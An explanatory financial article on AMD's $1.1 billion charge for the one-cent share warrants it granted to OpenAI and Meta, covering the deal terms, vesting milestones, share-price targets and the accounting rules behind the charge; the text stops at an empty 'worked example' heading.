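# AMD's $1.1 billion charge for share warrants granted to OpenAI and Meta

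## The chip agreements and the warrants that came with them

On 3 November 2026 Advanced Micro Devices (AMD), an American chipmaker, reported a charge of $1.1 billion against its profit for the quarter that ended on 26 September. The charge involved no cash payment and came from two warrants, a kind of share option, that AMD had granted to OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, and to Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, when each agreed to buy AMD's AI chips. Together the warrants would let the two customers buy up to 320 million AMD shares, about one-sixth of the company once the new shares are issued, for one cent each if they buy enough chips and meet several other conditions.

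AMD signed the agreements in October 2025 and February 2026. The $1.1 billion charge falls in the following summer quarter, when AMD began shipping the chips the agreements cover, and AMD published the figure in November. According to International Business Times' *The Deal With Meta & OpenAI Just Cost AMD $1.1 Billion* (2026), this was the first time the agreements had reduced AMD's reported earnings, and the previous quarter had no comparable charge.

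### What AMD sells to AI companies

AMD makes Epyc processors for servers, Ryzen processors for personal computers, and chips for game consoles. AI companies mostly want its Instinct accelerators, which are chips that perform a very large number of simple calculations at the same time. Training an AI model consists largely of such calculations, and so does inference, which means running the finished model for its users. Accelerators descend from graphics cards, and the industry still calls them GPUs (graphics processing units). AMD's data-centre business, which includes both Epyc and Instinct, took in $8.5 billion of the company's $13.4 billion in third-quarter revenue (Blackwood, 2026, *AMD reports third-quarter revenue of $13.4 billion, up 45% Y-Y*).

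The newest Instinct generation is the MI450 series, of which AMD now ships the MI455X in volume. A large model does not fit on one chip, so the chips that run it have to exchange data constantly, and suppliers have started to sell them already wired together in a rack. AMD's rack, Helios, holds 72 MI455X GPUs and 18 Epyc processors of the newest generation (code name "Venice"), plus networking equipment and AMD's ROCm software, according to 杨 (2026), in *AMD苏姿丰：预计Helios机柜的交付将在四季度放量*. Mujtaba (2026), in *AMD Unveils Helios, Its Next-Gen AI Powerhouse*, put the price at $5 million to $5.5 million a rack.

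Nvidia leads this market by a wide margin, and AMD has spent years trying to win some of it (Wheatley, 2026, *AMD beats expectations as agentic AI sparks its data center revenue growth*). Part of Nvidia's lead comes from its programming platform, CUDA. Nvidia released it in 2007, and AI developers wrote much of their code for it, so a customer that moves to AMD has to adapt and retune programs that already work. Nvidia also had a 72-GPU rack on the market more than a year before AMD's Helios. Blackwood describes AMD's recent products as an attempt to compete on the complete rack and the software, which determine how much performance a customer gets in practice.

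The software gap may be narrowing. On the November call with analysts, AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, said that one engineer at the AI company Anthropic had used its Claude model to get Anthropic's latest model running on a rack of older Instinct chips in a weekend, according to the Chinese translation in 东方财富网's *AI算力爆发！AMD财报会：数据中心营收近乎翻倍 明年收入占比将破80%* (2026). AMD sells the chips and has an interest in telling this story, but it suggests why AMD might value a customer like OpenAI or Meta for more than the money. Such a customer has engineers who will find and fix the faults in AMD's software, and other buyers will notice that it chose AMD.

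### Why the orders are in gigawatts

These agreements measure quantities of chips by the electrical power the chips draw, in gigawatts. A gigawatt is a billion watts, about the output of a large nuclear reactor.

Ordering chips by the gigawatt is unusual, but it has practical advantages. The agreements run for years and cover several generations of chip, and in 2025 nobody could have known how many units of a 2029 product a customer would need. Electricity is also one of the main limits on how fast anyone can build a data centre, so a customer that has secured a gigawatt of power knows how large an order it can run. *從EPYC到Helios，AMD與Meta攜手擴展AI的未來* (台灣產經新聞網, 2026), a text from AMD about its work with Meta, explains that at this scale engineers have to settle power, cooling, networking, memory and software together from the start and cannot leave any of them until final testing.

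孙 (2026) reported in *AMD砸67亿入股Meta！首批Helios系统已安装测试* that Meta is building four computing clusters of more than one gigawatt each. If one Helios rack and its share of the cooling drew 200 kilowatts, a round number assumed for illustration, a gigawatt would run 5,000 racks, or 360,000 GPUs. The true count will depend on the chip generation, since a gigawatt runs fewer chips when each draws more power. A figure in gigawatts also doesn't set a price.

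### Shares, warrants and vesting

A share is one unit of ownership in a company. A warrant, which the company issues, gives its holder the right to buy new shares at a fixed price, called the exercise price, until a set date. Using that right is called exercising the warrant. Often the holder must first earn the right by meeting conditions the company has set, and the warrant vests when the holder has met them.

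Suppose a furniture maker has 900 shares, which trade at $50 each. To win a hotel chain as a customer, it offers a supply contract along with a five-year warrant to buy 100 new shares at one cent each. The warrant vests when the chain has bought 1,000 beds. If the chain stops at 800, it gets no shares. If it buys all 1,000, it can pay one dollar in total for shares worth $5,000 at the market price. After that purchase, the furniture maker's earlier owners hold 90% of the company instead of all of it.

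AMD's warrants work the same way, with bigger numbers and more conditions. OpenAI would pay $1.6 million for its full 160 million shares. Because the exercise price is so close to zero, a vested share is worth almost its entire market price to the holder, whether or not AMD's shares have risen since the deal.

News reports often call these warrants "options", which can confuse them with ordinary traded options. An ordinary traded option on AMD shares is a contract between investors. AMD is not a party to it and receives nothing from it, and a buyer who exercises one gets shares that already exist. Most last weeks or months. EconoTimes' *AMD Reports Record $13.38 Billion Quarter as Options Trade Nears Expiry* (2026) described one position that was due to expire on 4 November, the day after AMD reported its results. OpenAI's warrant lasts five years, and AMD has to issue new shares when OpenAI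 exercises it.

An employee stock option is more similar, because the company also issues new shares and the holder also has to wait for vesting. But an employee's options normally vest if they stay in the job, and the exercise price is normally the market price on the day of the grant, so the options pay only if the shares go up afterwards. OpenAI's and Meta's warrants vest mainly as the two companies buy chips, and the exercise price is one cent a share.

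### The OpenAI agreement

AMD and OpenAI signed the deal on 5 October 2025 and announced it the next morning. AMD disclosed the warrant and a purchase agreement for Instinct GPUs, both dated 5 October, in its *Form 8-K* (2025), the notice a US company uses to tell investors of a major event.

AMD's agreement with OpenAI covered a total of six gigawatts of chips, over several years and several chip generations. OpenAI made a binding commitment to buy the first gigawatt, in MI450-series chips, either directly or through affiliates and third parties. The third parties matter because AI companies often rent computing power from cloud providers, which buy the chips. AMD described no binding commitment for the other five gigawatts.

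The warrant gives OpenAI a reason to buy those five gigawatts. In its text, AMD and OpenAI describe it as "a material inducement" for OpenAI to sign the supply agreement and as an incentive to make substantial purchases under it. The 160 million shares vest in batches, or tranches, as OpenAI's purchases grow from one gigawatt to six, with further conditions on AMD's share price and on OpenAI's technical and commercial progress. The warrant runs until 5 October 2030. With limited exceptions, OpenAI can transfer the warrant only to an affiliate, but it may sell the shares once it has them, subject to securities law.

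In their joint announcement (AMD, 2025), the two companies put it more softly, describing the warrant as a way "to further align strategic interests". Su spoke of a "true win-win". Neither Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, nor Greg Brockman, its president, mentioned the shares. Altman wanted computing capacity, and said AMD's chips would help OpenAI make progress faster and bring advanced AI to more people sooner. Brockman stressed collaboration "across every layer of the stack", from the chip up to the finished model.

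AMD's finance chief, Jean Hu, expected the partnership to bring in tens of billions of dollars in revenue and predicted that it would be "highly accretive" to AMD's non-GAAP earnings per share, meaning that it would raise them. Non-GAAP earnings are AMD's own adjusted figure, and AMD left the warrant charge out of that figure when the charge came a year later.

### The Meta agreement

Meta's deal followed less than five months later, on mostly the same terms. AMD issued the warrant on 23 February 2026 and announced the agreement the next day. In its *Form 8-K* (2026), AMD again reported a warrant for up to 160 million shares at one cent each, a binding order for the first gigawatt, and full vesting only at six gigawatts. This warrant expires on 23 February 2031.

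The two deals differ mainly in AMD's history with each customer. OpenAI's purchase agreement was new, whereas Meta's deal amended a master purchase agreement from May 2023. Before the amendment, Meta had installed millions of Epyc processors and large numbers of earlier Instinct GPUs, and the two companies had developed the Helios design together through the Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares hardware designs. So AMD was letting an established customer buy shares for one cent each in return for a much larger order. Meta's first gigawatt is also to use a version of the MI450 that AMD is customising for Meta's workloads.

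In the announcement from AMD (2026), Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said Meta wanted efficient computing for inference, to deliver what he calls personal superintelligence. He also wanted to "diversify our compute", meaning to depend less on any single supplier. Meta also buys from Nvidia, and a buyer that spends this heavily has an interest in keeping a second supplier competitive.

Su said the deal would place AMD "at the center of the global AI buildout". Hu expected substantial revenue growth over several years, and argued that the structure of the warrant "tightly aligns AMD and Meta around execution". That argument has some merit, because a customer that may own a large block of AMD shares gains when AMD's products work and sell, and it receives the shares only if it buys those products. But the alignment weakens once Meta has the shares, because it can then sell them.

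### Deliveries up to November 2026

Both announcements scheduled the first gigawatt to start in the second half of 2026. Su told analysts in November 2025 that AMD was planning several quarters ahead with OpenAI to ensure that power and parts would be available, according to Constellation Research's *AMD's data center, PC units shine in Q3*. By late July 2026, Helios was in full production and due to ship by the end of the third quarter, according to The Straits Times' *AMD says its newest AI server is in full production* (2026). The article also reported that OpenAI planned to deploy Helios on a massive scale and speed up deployment through 2027. Meta already had early access, and its engineers were testing the racks with AMD's engineers.

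AMD started on schedule. Kovar (2026) reported in *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand* that AMD shipped the MI455X in volume during the third quarter. Su said on 3 November, according to the same report, that Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle had brought their first Helios racks online and were running their latest models on them.

Systems described as "online" may still be in testing. A week earlier, AMD had announced that Helios was running at Meta, on the same day that it pledged to invest $1 billion in Meta's shares. *AMD to invest $1bn in Meta* (Dina, 2026) reports that Meta had installed the first systems and was testing them, with a broader deployment to follow "in the near future". It also reports that Meta "will deploy" its custom Instinct GPU, so it is unclear whether the racks being tested contain the chip that Meta's first gigawatt is supposed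 to use.

Less is known about OpenAI. Its first racks work, and it has started deploying the gigawatt in the half-year the agreement specified. In the remarks Kovar quotes, Su did not give a quantity for any customer's racks.

The money gives a rough upper limit. At 5,000 racks to the gigawatt and Mujtaba's price, a gigawatt of Helios would cost $25 billion or more. That is about three times what AMD's entire data-centre business took in during the quarter, Epyc processors included. The estimate is crude, but it would have to be wrong by a very large factor for either customer to have received its first gigawatt by 26 September. AMD's quarterly filing fits this: as International Business Times reported, none of the warrant shares had vested by that date. (That fact would not settle the matter alone, since vesting also depends on AMD's share price.)

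Su told analysts that production of the MI450 series and Helios was still at an early stage. She expected deployments to rise substantially in the fourth quarter, when Dell, HPE, Lenovo, Supermicro and other manufacturers start shipping their own Helios systems. Demand exceeds what AMD can make, and Eastmoney (东方财富网) lists wafers, packaging and high-bandwidth memory among the constraints on production.

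AMD and its customers plan to deploy roughly three gigawatts in total in 2027. An analyst asked on the call whether the customers would have the financing and land. Su replied that AMD had planned the expansion with them and knew which data centres the GPUs were going to. If OpenAI and Meta are each to take a full six gigawatts before their warrants expire, the two together will need almost three gigawatts every year from now on.

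## What must happen before OpenAI and Meta can buy the shares

A customer could buy chips at that pace and still end up without AMD shares. Each tranche of shares vests only when the customer has reached a specified purchase milestone and AMD's stock has reached a specified price. The customer must then meet further technical and commercial conditions before it can buy the shares.

AMD filed both contracts with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). OpenAI's warrant is AMD's *Exhibit 4.1*, attached to the October 2025 notice, and Meta's is AMD's *Warrant to Purchase Shares of Common Stock* (2026). Most of the text is public, but AMD blacked out the schedules that contain the targets. Investors have only a few numbers, which come from a paragraph in each of AMD's notices.

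### Purchase milestones

According to the summary in AMD's notice, OpenAI's first tranche vests after AMD delivers one gigawatt of MI450 chips, and the last vests only once purchases reach six gigawatts. Chips that affiliates or third parties buy for OpenAI count towards the total.

AMD described the same range for Meta in slightly different words. Meta's first tranche vests on "shipment" of the chips, while OpenAI's vests on delivery. The quantity is a "gigawatt equivalent" of "certain" Instinct products. A third party's purchases count only if they are for the sole benefit of Meta or its affiliates, so purchases by a cloud company that rents AMD chips to several customers may not count toward Meta's milestones.

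The milestones are expensive to reach. On a call AMD (2026) held the day after issuing Meta's warrant, finance chief Jean Hu said she expected revenue of "significant double digit billions of dollars per gigawatt". Even at $10 billion a gigawatt, the lowest figure that fits her description, Meta would have to buy $60 billion of chips to earn its last tranche.

Both summaries refer to delivery or shipment for the first gigawatt, but to purchases for the rest. The difference could matter if a customer places its last order in the summer of 2030 and receives the chips in 2031, after OpenAI's warrant has expired. OpenAI would then get the shares only if the order counts as the purchase. The published text doesn't specify whether it does, or how to convert racks into gigawatts, for instance whether to include the power used for cooling.

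### Share-price targets

Each tranche also has a target for AMD's share price. The targets rise with each tranche and reach $600 for the last one in both warrants. AMD has not published the lower targets.

A price target partly protects AMD's other shareholders, because AMD issues new shares only after the existing ones have reached a certain value. But with a price target, OpenAI and Meta can do everything AMD asked of them as customers and still be unable to buy the shares because the stock market fell.

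AMD said that vesting for OpenAI also depends on "stock performance thresholds" in addition to the price targets, but did not define them. They might require the price to hold for a number of days, or AMD's shares to do better than a market index. In its notice about Meta, AMD mentioned only "stock price thresholds". OpenAI may therefore face an additional test, but both notices are short, and AMD's lawyers could have summarised two similar schedules differently.

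### Why vested shares may still be out of reach

OpenAI and Meta can buy vested warrant shares only after they have also met the exercise conditions. The contracts use the terms "Vested Warrant Shares" and "Exercisable Warrant Shares" for the two stages. In an ordinary employee option plan, employees can usually exercise their options once they vest.

Suppose one of OpenAI's tranches contained 20 million shares (an invented number). The shares vest once OpenAI buys enough chips and AMD's stock reaches the target, but OpenAI can't buy them until it also meets the tranche's exercise conditions. If it meets those some months later, it can then buy the shares at any time until the warrant expires. If it never meets them, its right to buy the vested shares expires with the warrant, as it does for any unvested shares.

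*Latham Advises AMD in Partnership With Meta to Deploy 6 Gigawatts*, published by AMD's law firm, Latham & Watkins, says that vesting depends partly on AMD's share price and that exercise depends on what Meta achieves. AMD's notice also describes the exercise conditions as ones Meta fulfills. This suggests that these conditions, unlike the share price, are largely within the customer's control. AMD has disclosed only that they are "technical and commercial". This is a guess, but they could involve getting models to run well on AMD's software, which AMD badly wants from these customers.

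Vesting therefore does not guarantee that OpenAI will get its first shares or be able to sell them.

### The blacked-out schedules

AMD removed the contents of all six attachments, Exhibits A to F, from both warrants. Exhibits A to C are forms and a standard legal notice, which matter little to most investors. Exhibit D lists buyers to whom the customer may not sell its shares. Exhibit E is the vesting schedule, and Exhibit F contains the exercise conditions.

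AMD stated in the filing that the information omitted from the public copy of Meta's contract is "not material", meaning investors don't need it, and that AMD treats it as private or confidential. The claim that it isn't material is harder to defend for a schedule that governs 160 million shares than for a minor detail such as a mailing address. AMD could reply that its summary already contains the important points, namely the first gigawatt, the sixth, and the $600 target. ABI Research's *AMD Expands Partnership with Meta on 6 GW* also notes that the share-price and delivery milestones are missing from the public filing.

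The summary does not give the number or size of the tranches. If each warrant had six equal tranches, one per gigawatt, a tranche would contain about 26.7 million shares, worth $12.9 billion at AMD's closing price of about $484 on 3 November 2026. But AMD may have put most of the shares in the later tranches, to reward purchases that the customers have not committed to, or it may have put many in the early ones, to get the customers to sign. An investor who knew that OpenAI was about to receive its first gigawatt could not tell whether this would release five million shares or fifty million.

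AMD's notice about OpenAI included the warrant, an agreement about reselling the shares and a press release, but not the supply agreement. The warrant uses definitions from the supply agreement, so outsiders can't look up what some of the warrant's words mean.

### How Meta's warrant differs from OpenAI's

OpenAI's warrant had been public for more than four months when Meta signed its own, which is clearly a revision of OpenAI's. The table lists the substantive differences.

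| Term | OpenAI | Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Related purchase contract | New supply agreement of 5 October 2025 | Eighth amendment to a 2023 purchase agreement |
| Stated purpose | Inducement to sign, incentive to buy | No such statement |
| First tranche | Delivery of one gigawatt of MI450 chips | Shipment of the equivalent of one gigawatt of certain Instinct chips |
| Chips bought by third parties | Count | Count if for the sole benefit of Meta or its affiliates |
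| Share price | Targets up to $600, plus "stock performance thresholds" | Targets up to $600 |
| Expiry | 5 October 2030 | 23 February 2031, with up to 180 more days if only regulatory approval is missing |
| Who can receive the warrant without AMD's consent | OpenAI's parent company and its subsidiaries; outside investors in one special case | Affiliates that Meta controls |
| Sale of shares to a barred buyer | AMD needs a reasonable ground to refuse | AMD can refuse without one |
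| Sale of a large block to an unknown buyer | OpenAI must try to check that the buyer is not barred | No duty to check |
| Public offering through banks | No general exemption from the barred-buyer and notice rules | Exempt from both |
| Five business days' notice of a large private sale | From 10 million shares | From 10 million shares or 10% of average daily trading, whichever is greater |
| Pledging and hedging | Named among the restricted dealings | Not named |
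| Antitrust approvals | AMD controls the strategy | AMD and Meta control it jointly |
| Market value of a share at exercise | AMD works it out | AMD and Meta work it out together, with a procedure for choosing appraisers |
| Right to have AMD register shares for resale | Until 5 October 2033 | Until 23 February 2036 |
| Help with the holder's securities filings | No such duty | AMD must cooperate |
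| Changes AMD can make alone | Include correcting errors and ambiguities | Do not include these |
| Confidentiality clause in the warrant | Yes | No |
| Tax description | Discount or allowance on products supplied | Discount, allowance or rebate on products purchased or leased |

Many of these changes give Meta slightly more control or freedom, as might be expected for a long-standing customer with a large legal department and a precedent to work from. The exceptions are the narrower rules on transferring the warrant and on third-party purchases, and AMD's greater freedom to refuse a sale to a barred buyer. The differences look small compared with the conditions the two warrants share, unless the undisclosed schedules differ more than the summaries suggest.

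Meta may be able to count AMD chips it leases toward the purchase milestones for earning shares. Its tax clause refers to the purchase or lease of the products in Exhibit E, the vesting schedule.

OpenAI's special exception for outside investors concerns the Investment Company Act of 1940, a US law that regulates companies whose main business is holding securities. A company in another business can fall under the Act by accident if its securities grow too large relative to its other assets. This risk is plausible for OpenAI, whose 160 million AMD shares would be worth about $77 billion at $484 each. If OpenAI's lawyers cannot give an unqualified opinion that the Act does not apply to it, OpenAI may transfer the warrant or the shares to institutional investors, including its own shareholders, but not to AMD's competitors.

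The purchases need antitrust approval because US law requires companies to notify the authorities before some large share purchases and then wait. AMD must issue the shares within five business days of the exercise or the approval, whichever comes later. Meta's 180-day extension covers a purchase still awaiting regulatory approval on the expiry date. It does not give Meta extra time to buy chips or meet exercise conditions. OpenAI has no such extension but may not need one, because its exercisable shares convert automatically at expiry and AMD can issue them once regulators approve.

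### Expiry and early termination

At 5 p.m. New York time on 5 October 2030, OpenAI loses the right to buy any shares that have not vested and any vested shares that are not yet exercisable. AMD treats any exercisable shares that OpenAI has not bought by then as exercised, so OpenAI doesn't lose them by missing the deadline. Meta's warrant works the same way on its own expiration date.

The same thing happens earlier if AMD ends the supply agreement "for cause", which normally means the other side has seriously broken it. The customer keeps what it has fully earned and loses the rest. What counts as cause depends on the unpublished agreement. There is also no public rule for what happens to the warrant if the supply agreement ends another way, such as when the customer terminates it or both sides agree to stop. The warrant would presumably stay in force until it expires, but a customer that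 had stopped buying chips could not reach any more purchase milestones.

### Paying for the shares

OpenAI can pay the exercise price in cash, at one cent a share, or use what the contract calls a cashless exercise. In a cashless exercise it gives up a few of the shares in place of the money. The warrant contains a formula for the number of shares it then receives:

X = Y(A − B) / A

Here X is the number of shares AMD issues, Y is the number of shares for which OpenAI exercises the warrant, A is the market value of one AMD share, and B is the exercise price. Under the contract, A is AMD's average share price over the five trading days before the exercise, weighted by trading volume, so that one unusual day has less effect.

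Suppose OpenAI had earned all 160 million shares and the five-day average was $484. Then

X = 160,000,000 × (484 − 0.01) / 484 ≈ 159,996,694.2

AMD would round the number of shares down to 159,996,694 and pay OpenAI $104 in cash for the remaining fraction. OpenAI would give up 3,306 shares instead of paying $1.6 million.

The method makes hardly any difference here because the exercise price is only one cent a share. It matters much more for a warrant with an ordinary exercise price. If the exercise price were $400, the same formula would give OpenAI only about 27.8 million shares, since most of the 160 million would go towards paying it. Because the holders pay almost nothing for the shares, the main obstacle to getting them is meeting the warrants' conditions.

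### Votes, dividends and resale

Neither customer can vote at AMD's shareholder meetings or receive dividends on the warrant shares until it has exercised the warrant and become the registered owner, even if it already has the right to buy the shares.

If AMD paid a cash dividend, the number of shares under the warrant would rise to compensate the holder. With the stock at $484 and a dividend of $1, the contract multiplies 160 million by 484/483, which adds about 331,000 shares. At $483 each, the expected price after the payment, these are worth $160 million, the same as the dividend on 160 million shares. The holder would still have to earn the additional shares before it could buy them.

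AMD must also keep enough unissued shares available to satisfy the warrants, which should not be difficult. In its accounts for the quarter that ended in June, AMD (2026) listed 4,000 million authorised shares, the most it can issue without changing its charter, and 1,632 million already issued. The difference of 2,368 million is more than seven times what the two warrants could require, although employee share plans use some of it.

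OpenAI and Meta can sell shares once they own them, but AMD issues the shares privately, and US law restricts public resale of such shares unless the company registers them with the SEC or an exemption applies. Both customers therefore got separate agreements on registration. OpenAI can demand that AMD register shares worth at least $100 million. It can also demand up to three sales through underwriters, the banks that place shares with investors, but no more than one in any twelve months. If AMD sells new shares itself, OpenAI can ask to include its own. OpenAI's registration rights last three years beyond the warrant, and Meta's last five.

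OpenAI and Meta may not knowingly sell AMD shares to buyers on a secret list in Exhibit D without AMD's consent. The list probably includes AMD's competitors. Both customers may still sell on the open market, where they don't know who is buying, so a listed buyer could get shares there. The list therefore mainly prevents OpenAI or Meta from selling a large block of shares directly to a listed buyer.

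### What happens if AMD reaches $600 too early

This has already happened. AMD's stock traded at a record $613.31 on Monday 21 September 2026, according to KSL's *AMD joins $1 trillion club as chipmakers rally on AI-driven demand*. It closed at $615.52, according to Smith (2026) in *AMD Stock Crosses $1 Trillion In Market Value For The First Time*. Neither customer had received close to a gigawatt of chips by then.

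AMD's share price alone did not release any shares. International Business Times reported that none had vested or become exercisable by 26 September, five days after the record close. For now, that means the answer is no to the question in Insider Monkey's headline, *AMD Crossed $600, So Does Meta Get 160 Million AMD Shares*.

Exhibit E presumably specifies whether the September price will count later, but it is blacked out. If a target stays met once the stock has reached it, OpenAI and Meta may already have passed the hardest price test in their warrants. They would then need only to buy the chips and satisfy the exercise conditions, though OpenAI would also have to meet whatever the "stock performance thresholds" are. If the stock has to be at $600 when the customer reaches six gigawatts, the September record is irrelevant, and AMD would have to rise 24% from its 3 November close of about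 $484.

### What happens if the stock reaches a target and falls back

AMD's share price did not stay above $600. EconoTimes reports that it fell 10.88% on 30 October to close at $504.80, which implies a close of about $566 the day before. On 2 November it closed at $466.84, almost a quarter below its September record.

Whether AMD's stock ever met the $600 target depends on how the contract measures the price. The stock would have met it on 21 September if the contract counts a single trade or a closing price, but not if it requires a five-day average. The stock rose 9.95% that Monday, so it had closed at about $560 on the Friday, and it had gained roughly 25% in five days. The five closing prices therefore averaged about $570 at most.

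The published text does not confirm that the price targets use an average share price, but this seems likely. The public part of the warrant uses a five-day average for cashless exercise and a ten-day average for dividends, though neither applies to vesting. A company granting this many shares also would not want a brief price swing to decide whether they vest.

A share split raises a similar problem, because the public clauses adjust the number of warrant shares but not the $600 target. If AMD replaced each share with two, the stock price would roughly halve and each customer's warrant shares would double to 320 million. A $600 target would then be equivalent to $1,200 before the split, which would be odd, so Exhibit E probably covers this.

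### What happens if a customer buys six gigawatts and the price stays low

Suppose OpenAI completes its purchases in 2029 and AMD's stock never again trades above $550. If the September high doesn't count, the last tranche does not vest. OpenAI can still get the shares in earlier tranches whose price targets were reached, provided it has met their exercise conditions. If the stock did recover before October 2030, nothing in the public text would prevent the last tranche from vesting, although Exhibit E could contain an earlier deadline. After the expiry date, OpenAI can no longer get the last tranche's shares, and AMD keeps the revenue from all six gigawatts.

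AMD and the customer can change or waive any term of the warrant if both agree in writing, and the warrants contain no publicly disclosed requirement to ask AMD's shareholders first. AMD could lower the last target for a customer that had bought everything it promised, perhaps in return for another large order, but it has no obligation to do so.

If another company took over AMD, the public clauses would probably convert the warrant into a right to whatever AMD's shareholders received, such as shares in the buyer. But those clauses contain no rule on whether unvested shares would vest early, and a target for AMD's share price would make little sense once AMD's stock had stopped trading.

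### When the first shares could vest

AMD has not given a date. *AMD:s AI-avtal kostar över en miljard dollar* (Colliander, 2026) reports that AMD expects to say more about the timing during 2027. It also reports that existing shareholders' percentage ownership will start to fall only when OpenAI and Meta meet the conditions on deliveries and other commercial matters.

If OpenAI and Meta take most of the roughly three gigawatts planned for delivery in 2027, both could reach their first purchase milestone that year. The first share-price target is unknown, but the targets rise to a maximum of $600, so it may be well below that. The exercise conditions are harder to predict, so either company could still be unable to buy some shares that vest in 2027.

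## How accounting rules turn a warrant into a cost

AMD booked the $1.1 billion charge before any of the shares had vested. Under US accounting rules, a supplier books the cost of a customer's warrant gradually, as it sells the goods the customer must buy to earn the shares. For some warrants, the supplier must also update the cost each quarter as the warrant's value changes.

### Why a company books a cost without paying cash

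Suppose one manufacturer sells a machine for $800. Another sells an identical machine for $1,000 and gives the buyer $200 worth of its own shares. Both buyers pay a net $800. If the second manufacturer could leave the shares out of its accounts, it would report $200 more revenue and profit on the same deal, and any company could improve its reported results by paying customers in shares. The second manufacturer could also have sold those shares to investors for $200 and given the buyer the cash, and everyone would recognise that as a discount.

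Employee share options raised the same question much earlier. In 2004, the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), the private body that writes US accounting rules, decided that companies must book the value of these options as an expense. Many technology companies argued that options use no cash, and that shareholders already bear the cost when profit is divided among more shares. The usual reply is that these are different effects, because the expense is the value of what the company gave in return for the work, while the higher share count determines how the remaining profit is divided.

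AMD's *Form 10-Q* (2026), its report for the quarter ended 27 June, shows how this works for employees. AMD booked $990 million of stock-based compensation in the first half of 2026, which reduced its profit before tax by that amount. It added the $990 million back in its cash-flow statement because no cash had left the company. It also added the same amount to paid-in capital, the part of shareholders' equity that records what a company has received for its shares.

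### Why the cost comes off revenue

AMD books most of the cost of employee shares as research spending, because most of the employees who receive them work in research. A customer that receives shares for buying chips has done no work for AMD. Under ASC 606, the FASB's revenue standard, a supplier therefore reduces the selling price by the value of any cash, credit or shares it gives a customer.

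There is an exception for payments that buy a separate good or service from the customer. If a chipmaker gave a customer shares in return for advertising, it would book them as an advertising cost up to the fair value of the advertising, and only the excess would reduce revenue. OpenAI and Meta might help AMD improve its software, but the tax clauses in both warrants describe the shares as a discount or allowance on AMD's products. Tax wording does not decide the accounting, though it would be awkward for AMD to call the shares a discount for tax purposes and a fee for services in its accounts.

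The rule also covers payments to companies further down the supply chain. If a cloud provider buys AMD's chips and rents them to OpenAI, AMD probably still has to make the deduction, even though the cloud provider got no shares.

AMD already deducts ordinary rebates from revenue in this way, according to its *Form 10-K/A* (2026), an amendment to its 2025 annual report. The company estimates the most likely amount it will keep after returns, rebates and price protection, and books that amount as revenue. Price protection compensates distributors when AMD cuts the price of chips they have not yet sold. AMD counts these allowances among its most difficult and subjective estimates, even though it has years of data on how many customers earn their rebates. It has no comparable record for a warrant tied to six gigawatts of chips.

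### From the grant to the sale

Suppliers measure the deduction using ASC 718, the FASB's standard on share-based payment. The FASB wrote much of it for awards to employees, and a 2019 amendment to ASC 606 required suppliers to apply it to awards to customers as well.

The supplier first determines the grant date, the day it and the customer reach a shared understanding of the award's main terms. This is often the day they sign. If an important term, such as the exercise price, is still open, there is no grant date yet, and the supplier has to keep updating its estimate of the award's value until they settle that term.

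It then estimates the warrant's fair value on that date, roughly the price at which a willing buyer and seller would trade it. For an ordinary option, this estimate depends on the share price, the exercise price, the time left, interest rates and how much the stock tends to move. A warrant with a one-cent exercise price and no conditions is simpler to value because it is worth about the price of a share, less any dividends the holder will miss.

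A share-price target lowers that value, because in some cases the holder will get nothing. Suppose a share trades at $100 and will be worth either $160 or $60 in a year. Ignoring interest, today's price implies a 40% chance of the higher outcome:

0.4 × $160 + 0.6 × $60 = $100

A one-cent warrant that pays out only if the share reaches $150 is then worth about 0.4 × $160 = $64. The target has a 60% chance of being missed but reduces the warrant's value by only 36%, because the holder loses the share only when it is worth $60. Real share prices can follow many paths, so valuers usually simulate thousands of them and average the results, a method called Monte Carlo simulation.

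The supplier leaves purchase milestones out of the warrant's fair value. It makes a separate yes-or-no judgment about whether the customer is likely to reach each one ("probable" in ASC 718). If the supplier puts the chance at 30%, it books no cost yet for the tranche tied to that milestone, whereas a valuer would have included 30% of the tranche's value.

The supplier may later have to change its forecast of whether the customer will reach the milestone. Suppose a warrant worth $2,000 vests when a customer has bought ten machines at $1,000 each, and the supplier expects the customer to stop at six. It books the first six sales at the full $1,000. If the customer then orders four more, the supplier deducts $1,200 from that quarter's revenue, or $200 for each of the first six machines, and books the last four at $800 each. The final step is to spread the warrant's value over the goods that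 count towards the milestone, so if the supplier had expected ten sales from the beginning, it would have booked each one at $800.

The difference in treatment makes some practical sense. AMD's shares are publicly traded, so a valuer can use market data to estimate the chance that the price reaches $600. There is no market for the chance that OpenAI will buy a fourth gigawatt, and AMD's managers know far more about it than an outside valuer would.

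The type of condition matters most when one isn't met. If the customer stops short of a purchase milestone, the supplier reverses the cost it has booked for that tranche, which raises its revenue. If the customer buys everything but the stock never reaches its target, the deduction from revenue stays even though the customer gets no shares, because the supplier already allowed for that risk by using a lower fair value.

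Until recently, suppliers disagreed about how to classify a purchase milestone. Some treated it like a requirement that an employee stay in a job, and ASC 718 lets companies assume that employees will stay until they leave. A supplier that applied this assumption to customers could reduce revenue for shares it never expected to issue. In May 2025 the FASB issued an update, ASU 2025-04, which makes clear that targets based on a customer's purchases are performance conditions, so suppliers must judge whether the customer will probably meet them. ASC 606 normally requires companies to leave out uncertain revenue that they might later have to reverse, but the update clarifies that suppliers do not apply this rule to shares they give customers.

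Companies must adopt the update in financial years that begin after 15 December 2026, but may adopt it earlier. AMD's next financial year begins on 27 December 2026.

### Warrants valued once and warrants remeasured every quarter

So far the supplier has valued the warrant once, on the grant date. Companies do this when they classify a warrant as equity, meaning that they regard the holder as a future part-owner. Later changes in the share price, however large, then don't affect the warrant's fair value in the accounts.

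Companies must instead classify some warrants as liabilities, like debt, and update their fair value at the end of every quarter until the warrants are settled or reclassified. A warrant is usually a liability if the holder can demand cash in place of shares, or if the company owes a fixed dollar value of shares, however many shares that takes.

A warrant can also become a liability if it depends on a condition outside the types ASC 718 allows for equity treatment. Those types are service, performance connected with the issuer's business, and the issuer's share price. If a chipmaker's warrant also depended on the price of copper, the chipmaker would have to treat it as a liability, even if it could settle the warrant only in shares. A target based only on the customer's own business could have the same effect.

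Under ASC 606, the supplier's revenue reflects the warrant's value on the grant date. The supplier must show later changes in value caused by the share price elsewhere in its income statement, but the standard doesn't specify a line. One company could include them in operating expenses, and another could put them below operating profit, next to interest and investment gains.

The company also never has to pay cash to settle this kind of liability. When the holder exercises the warrant, the company issues the shares and moves the liability into shareholders' equity.

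### A worked example

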